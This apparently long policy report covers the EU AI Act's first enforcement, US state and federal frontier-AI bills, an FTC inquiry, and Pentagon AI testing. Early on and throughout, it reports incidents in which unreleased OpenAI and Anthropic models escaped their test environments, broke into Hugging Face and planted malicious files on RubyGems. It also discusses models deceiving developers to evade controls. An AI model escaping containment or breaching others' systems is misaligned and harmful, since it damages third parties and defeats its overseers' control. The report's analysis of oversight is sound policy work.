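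The first serious test came from accidents that happened before the Commission could fine anyone, including the Hugging Face break-in and the escapes of Anthropic's models. In September, Google disclosed a similar accident. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's systems had also infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems were only seeking internet access for harmless tasks.

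The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report a "serious incident" without undue delay. OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face incident. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident. The Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

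The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's escape might not count if it caused no harm, although nuclear regulators found near misses especially useful. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

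By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the new powers. It asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

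On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

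Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating the two companies separately.

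### Does the Act cover a test?

Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research, but a company would find it hard to claim this for a model it meant to sell.

The companies have a good argument from the Act's wording that OpenAI had no duties under it for the model that escaped, at least until the company released it. OpenAI's models were unreleased, and the company was testing them. Recital 25 of the Act's preamble states that the exemption extends to research and testing aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before release.

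The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The notification rule supports this view, because a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. But this does not prove that every other duty starts at the same time.

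The Commission also told MLex that internal use, including testing, might count as placing a model on the market. An official guide, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives this argument some support. A provider that puts a model into service within its own system has placed the model on the market, and the exception for purely internal uses does not apply to systemic-risk models. The argument is therefore much weaker if staff were only testing the model than if they were already using it for ordinary work. Another weakness is that the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU, and both companies are based in California.

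The agents reached real computers, so the Commission could argue that the tests took place in real-world conditions. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial outside a laboratory, and the companies did not plan for their models to escape. A court might still decide that the exemption ends when a model leaves its test environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" there.

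Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Act is a product law, and its main concepts concern goods already on sale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects to the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately: "That is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks lawmakers must change the Act if the exemption covers these tests.

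The Commission might avoid part of the dispute by examining how the companies assessed and reduced the risks of models they have since released in Europe. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that the accidents happened before August 2026, when the power to fine them began, although their duties had already applied for a year by then.

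Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks withdrawing a model may not prevent the next accident, because the company can say it has switched to a different one. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises under the code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to specify what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the fault. Such a rule would have been more useful than a recall in July.

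### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. That is about one person for each company that received a request for information. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 but no power to compel anyone. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

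The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but qualified testers are scarce. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the law gives the Office enough power, but that the Commission must provide the money, expertise and political support to use that power quickly.

Legal powers can make up for some of this shortage. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, a provider that blocks an evaluation of a model covered by the Act has risked a fine. But access is useful only if the Office's staff can find faults that the company's own testers missed, and the Office has not yet published an evaluation that would show whether they can.

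### A regulator inside a political body

The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. After it fined Google $1 billion under another law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The officials who decide whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic therefore work for an institution that might have to negotiate with Washington over the consequences. The pressure does not always work, since the Commission did fine Google, but it could still affect the size of a fine or whether the Commission opens a case, and the public would find that hard to detect.

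Novelli and colleagues compared three designs for an EU regulator. A department within the Commission gives political leaders the most control, while a separate agency gives them less. They preferred a combination of a Commission department and one or more agencies. The EU put the Office inside the Commission. This gives it access to the Commission's lawyers and experience of fining large companies, but the Act gives the head of the Office no protected term.

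The Office's powers are more secure than its staffing because they come from legislation, which the British and American testing bodies lack. The Commission could remove them only by persuading both the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the Act. The scientific panel also adds some protection, since officials who ignored a formal alert from it could expect questions.

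### Slow rules and European firms

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and gained its power over general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. Enforcement may take years too. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and fined the company about two years later, in December 2025. An AI developer can replace the model under investigation several times in two years.

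The Commission thinks a gradual start lets it learn from the first rules before it applies the next. It can also raise or lower the computing threshold without a new law, and the code can change faster than the Act. An early request for information may also help. Christoph thinks platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions, well before the first fine. None of this would help much if a court found that the Act does not cover testing, because closing that gap would require new legislation. The Commission must report on a few parts of the Act by August 2028, but its review of the whole Act is not due until August 2029.

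Other critics think the EU regulates too much. A commentary in The Decision Magazine argues that compliance costs and slower launches may have ensured that no European company wins the race to build artificial general intelligence. It concedes that Europe may already have been behind, because American companies have more private capital and talent and China has a closely integrated industrial policy.

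The provisions on general-purpose models are a weak example of this problem. The strictest duties apply only to the most powerful models, and both OpenAI and Mistral must meet them in Europe. Most European firms buy AI models instead of training them, so they benefit when suppliers have to document their models. The complaint is stronger for the separate rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because those rules apply to many more businesses. The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Christoph points out that the proposal did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

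## State laws and bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. California passed the country's first law on frontier models in 2025, and other states have followed. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for a national law.

### California's transparency law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2025, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

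The act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It targets *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

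A large developer must:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets its risk limits, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the risks of internal deployment.
- Publish a report on each new model by the day of release, with a summary of its risk assessment.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.
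- Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The company decides what to promise in its framework. If it breaks those promises, fails to report or makes a false statement about its risks, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and the EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much. The act also lets a company weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

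SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general, a federal agency or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or use a contract to silence them. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. That could help part-time directors, like those on OpenAI's safety committee, who might not otherwise hear about a problem.

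It is doubtful whether the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The act defines four kinds of critical incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round the barriers between them, but the company could argue that they did not deceive anyone.

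According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the law is meant to avoid acting either too early or too late by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. It lets companies design their own precautions and has government check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

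So far the act relies more on trust than on verification. It gives officials no right to enter a company or test a model. The Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential, and its first annual summary, which will omit company names, is not due before January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether companies report what they should. Few people can do this kind of checking, and they move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

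### New York and the audit states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's version would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed the ban.

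Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits Illinois, Virginia and California with starting to fill this gap in 2026. The coalition helped with some of these bills, so it is not neutral. Still, the laws differ in useful ways.

Illinois has gone furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. California passed two complementary laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB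 1405 creates a register of auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Illinois requires audits, while California is still deciding who is qualified to do them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so auditors who visit them to meet the Illinois requirement may well need to be on California's register. If California's working groups set a low standard for auditors, the quality of the Illinois audits could suffer too.

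A state can regulate developers based elsewhere if they sell to its residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. But Congress can override state laws, and in June 2026 it seemed that it might do so.

### From one national rule to a minimum

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that its wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. In return, the draft would allow heavier fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with the states' limits of $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year could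 cost $365 million.

The federal draft also covered near misses better than the state laws did, since an event could count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developers, which the state laws include.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require an under secretary in the Commerce Department to license private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they used internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Congress's audit office would check the auditors'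 independence every year. The government could suspend a model's development or deployment only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out a weakness in this design. The commerce secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, whereas the president nominates every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes this to a quirk of naming, since the June draft gave much the same duties to the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre, whom the secretary would also have appointed. Whatever the cause, one of the world's most important AI regulators would have depended on a single cabinet member.

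The July bill would have overridden fewer state laws than the June draft. States would have kept their powers over areas such as child safety and privacy, a change that Trahan's office says won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected. But the bill would still have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September a coalition that included ARI (2026), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, wrote to the Senate to demand, at a minimum, binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further.

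The three proposals of December 2026 all meet the last demand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table compares the three proposals with a draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

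| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
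| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Some would lapse |
| Liability, timing and other terms | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for unintended harm to third parties; most measures start after 18 months | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |

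FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three bills. Without binding standards, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but not that those rules are good enough.

MONITOR would turn the Trump administration's informal control over releases into a legal duty. Developers would know they needed approval and could hold officials to the law's terms. But approval before release does not by itself address accidents during testing, a problem Schiff seems aware of. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted the law to require them everywhere.

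The SAFE AI Act would meet all three of the coalition's demands. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment and before release. They would work for the government, so a company could not ask them to leave, though an administration could still reassign them. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would have a clearer route to compensation.

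The draft is also the first to deal directly with AI that speeds up AI research. It would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the inputs to model development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would be much easier to enforce than one on capabilities. METR and Anthropic already disagree about how to describe the speed-up in Anthropic's research, and a legal limit would give a company a reason to argue for the lower figure.

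Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the emergency power to halt a model, but for the first 18 months would have no embedded evaluators to supply evidence for using it. Hiring them may realistically take that long because few people can do the work, but it is too long to leave companies' internal models unexamined. Duties that need little staff, such as reporting incidents, could therefore sensibly start much earlier.

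### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control.

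The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from California's SB 53, where they serve a different purpose. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company has to assess and write about, which is a small burden. The draft uses them to limit when the government may act, and the word "imminent" makes that limit much stricter. A model that could help someone make a weapon might be on sale for months before anyone tried to use it that way. At release, officials might be able to show that a disaster was likely eventually, but not that one was imminent.

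Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. He also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

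Anthropic replied that the draft was a legal version of proposals it had been making publicly since June, which it called "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." But The Next Web reported that the company conceded the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. In June the Commerce Department had forced Claude Fable 5 offline with a letter that gave no details of the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have needed to persuade a judge first, and it would almost certainly have failed if other models really could do the same thing. But a fast hearing would protect a company from arbitrary orders even if the government had to show only a serious risk. Requiring the government to show an imminent catastrophe also protects the company from well-founded orders.

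### What the Constitution allows

Any law that requires approval before release will probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which makes courts suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked basic safeguards. The Court required that the censor bear the burden of proof and decide quickly, and that a court review the decision promptly.

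Courts have not settled whether an AI model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expression and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never ruled. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code was speech but let the government regulate what the code did. Model weights are harder to classify because no person wrote them and few people could learn anything by reading them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

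A licensing law would therefore be easier to defend in court if it judged models by what they can do, such as breaking into a network, rather than by the opinions they express. It would also be easier to defend for models that run on a company's own computers than for published weights, which look more like a publication. A deadline for officials to decide and a quick appeal would help in either case. The commerce secretary's general power under the SAFE AI Act to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous would need clear criteria to survive a court challenge.

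Emergency orders have better support. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately when it posed an imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. The same approach could work for an AI model, with the government halting it immediately and the developer getting a hearing within days.

Government evaluators inside a company raise a different problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. It has made exceptions for closely regulated industries, including mining and firearms dealing, but in 2015 it counted only four. AI has no comparable history of regulation. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a company ask a judge to review a disputed demand before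 it has to comply, though this would cause some delay.

Private auditors avoid that difficulty but need an agency above them for the same reason that FINRA does. Courts have limited even transparency laws. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on contested subjects. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their own practices, which courts accept more readily. A developer could still argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion it should not have to publish.

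### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Existing agencies can act without a new law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic warned the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

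Unlike METR and CAISI, the FTC can take a company to court for refusing to answer these demands, and a judge can order the company to comply. The FTC can therefore ask what executives knew about a test that went wrong, and when they knew it, even if the model was never released.

The FTC's power to act on the answers is less certain. Besides deception, the law bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 an appeals court let the FTC use the unfairness rule against a hotel chain whose weak computer security had exposed its guests' card details. Careless containment of an AI agent is similar, but the FTC would have to show that it hurt consumers, and the clearest victims so far are other technology companies.

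The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. AI has few agreed safety standards that the FTC could write into an order. The frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish could help, since a false promise in one of them would be specific enough to enforce against.

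The FTC also answers to the White House more than it once did. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that negotiates over the White House Accord with companies the FTC could investigate. An investigation could put pressure on the companies in those talks, but officials might equally drop it in exchange for a promise.

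### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of all three proposals will have to reintroduce them. By mid-September 2026, committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

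After the elections, Transformer, the news site that Hashim edits, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Transformer favours such laws, so it may be somewhat too optimistic. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. That would require many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan proposal of the three, has only one Republican supporter.

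The provisions most likely to become law are probably those that already have support on several sides. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Outside evaluation appears in the accord that Trump signed, in Anthropic's draft and in all three congressional proposals. A law that combined published frameworks, outside evaluation and incident reports would resemble the FRONTIER Act. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Compulsory approval would be harder to pass, since Trump's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Limits on capability growth have the least support outside the SAFE AI Act.

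Senator Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. If she becomes its chair, she may have more influence over the text than any of the sponsors. In October, she set out six principles for a federal law in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She wants the law to cover other harms from AI as well as catastrophic risks. A broader bill could attract more votes, but it would also give more companies a reason to oppose it.

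The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects both, with AI at the top of the agenda. A congressional committee can demand internal records and question executives under oath, including about the warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, but it cannot order a company to change a model.

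## Military AI in the United States

Congress also oversees the Pentagon, which buys models from the companies that the new bills would regulate and uses them in war. Most of the other officials who check military AI work for the defence secretary. (Since September 2025 his department has also called itself the Department of War.)

### Who checks a weapon

In 1983, Congress created an independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the scandals that led to its creation included the M16 rifle jamming in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun repeatedly failing tests in the early 1980s. The defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

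Operational testing means trying out a weapon with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The president appoints the director of the office that oversees this testing, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director approves the test plans for major weapons, has access to the test data, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until these tests are complete, but the director cannot forbid production if the results are bad. The office covers every kind of weapon, and most of its work does not involve AI.

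The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most of them before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need.

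Some weapons do not need the review, including supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attack. The Patriot missile system is used for this kind of defense. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

The Defence Department's inspector general can investigate how the department buys and manages AI. One such evaluation covered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs much of the Pentagon's AI work (DoD Inspector General, 2024). But the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves war plans or intelligence, provided he tells Congress why. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025.

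The armed services committees of Congress can see classified material and write the annual defence act, and the appropriations committees control military funding. Both depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. The number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and the Pentagon now uses AI to help write them (Fortune, 2026). Lawmakers may therefore be relying on AI-drafted reports to check the Pentagon's use of AI.

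Civilian rules don't cover most military AI. The White House budget office's 2025 rules for AI in federal agencies exempt national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence, commanding troops and operating weapons, but not routine ones such as payroll. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI used solely for military purposes.

### Cuts at the testing office

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the testing office to shrink and to stop any work that was redundant or not required by statute. According to MeriTalk, he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year and appointed a Navy testing official to run the office temporarily and oversee them.

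A Senate committee asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine the order's effects. From January to June 2026, the auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed the testing office's staff and other Pentagon officials, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor that stores the office's test data.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised civilian positions:

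| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 rows add up to only 89, perhaps because they leave out two directorates that the office closed. According to Military Times, the work of one of them included emerging technologies. Losing that directorate may matter more for AI than the overall cut. The cyber team has almost recovered.

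The office's oversight list stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, then fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain all of this drop. Some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others. Even with the shorter list, the office had almost four programmes for every authorised civilian position in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts.

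Staff told GAO that they had taken on too many programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's support work stopped. Staff thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any such weapon, but an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find one.

The audit found that coverage was lowest among fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 of them, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to do more of this work. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

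The public also sees less now. In the summer of 2026, the office's annual reports disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter in which two Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth to explain why. The reports were unclassified, so secrecy is a weak justification for removing them. POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies online.

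Hegseth removed most of the staff of the Pentagon's testing office without an act of Congress, which he would have needed to abolish it. Congress responded in the defence act for 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's director to do the job. It also gave the office 60 days to report on how the cuts had affected testing, a deadline the office had missed by May.

### Testing as a barrier

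On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven leading projects. One, Swarm Forge, develops new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, builds AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Each project had to give a first demonstration within six months.

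The project leaders report progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Hegseth asked for measures of how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how much it helps their missions, but not for a count of errors or accidents.

Michael sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of things that can block progress includes "test and evaluation and certification," data sharing, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment."

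The board cannot waive the operational tests of major weapons, because a statute requires them, but only the Pentagon's own directive requires the senior review of autonomous weapons. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention that directive, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the review without the deputy secretary. If it can, the one review designed for autonomous weapons is easier to waive than the operational tests that apply to major weapons in general.

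The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for independent testing.

Michael is now responsible both for spreading AI through the armed forces and for controlling much of how they use it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of roles, and it worked badly. The Chief Digital and AI Office reported to the deputy secretary until 2025, when it moved under Michael. One of the office's leaders, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), says the change has helped it move faster. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI has not kept up. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

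The projects have moved quickly. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) reports that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. Agent Network is scheduled to deploy its first targeting agents within a year of starting.

### What a delay costs

Hegseth mainly argues that slow buying also kills soldiers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. His argument has some historical support. Marines in Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,100 bomb-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. He also argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so a country that tests for longer could face an enemy with better weapons.

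Warren and other critics reply that untested weapons kill soldiers too, as the M16 did. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the testing office "reckless and damaging."

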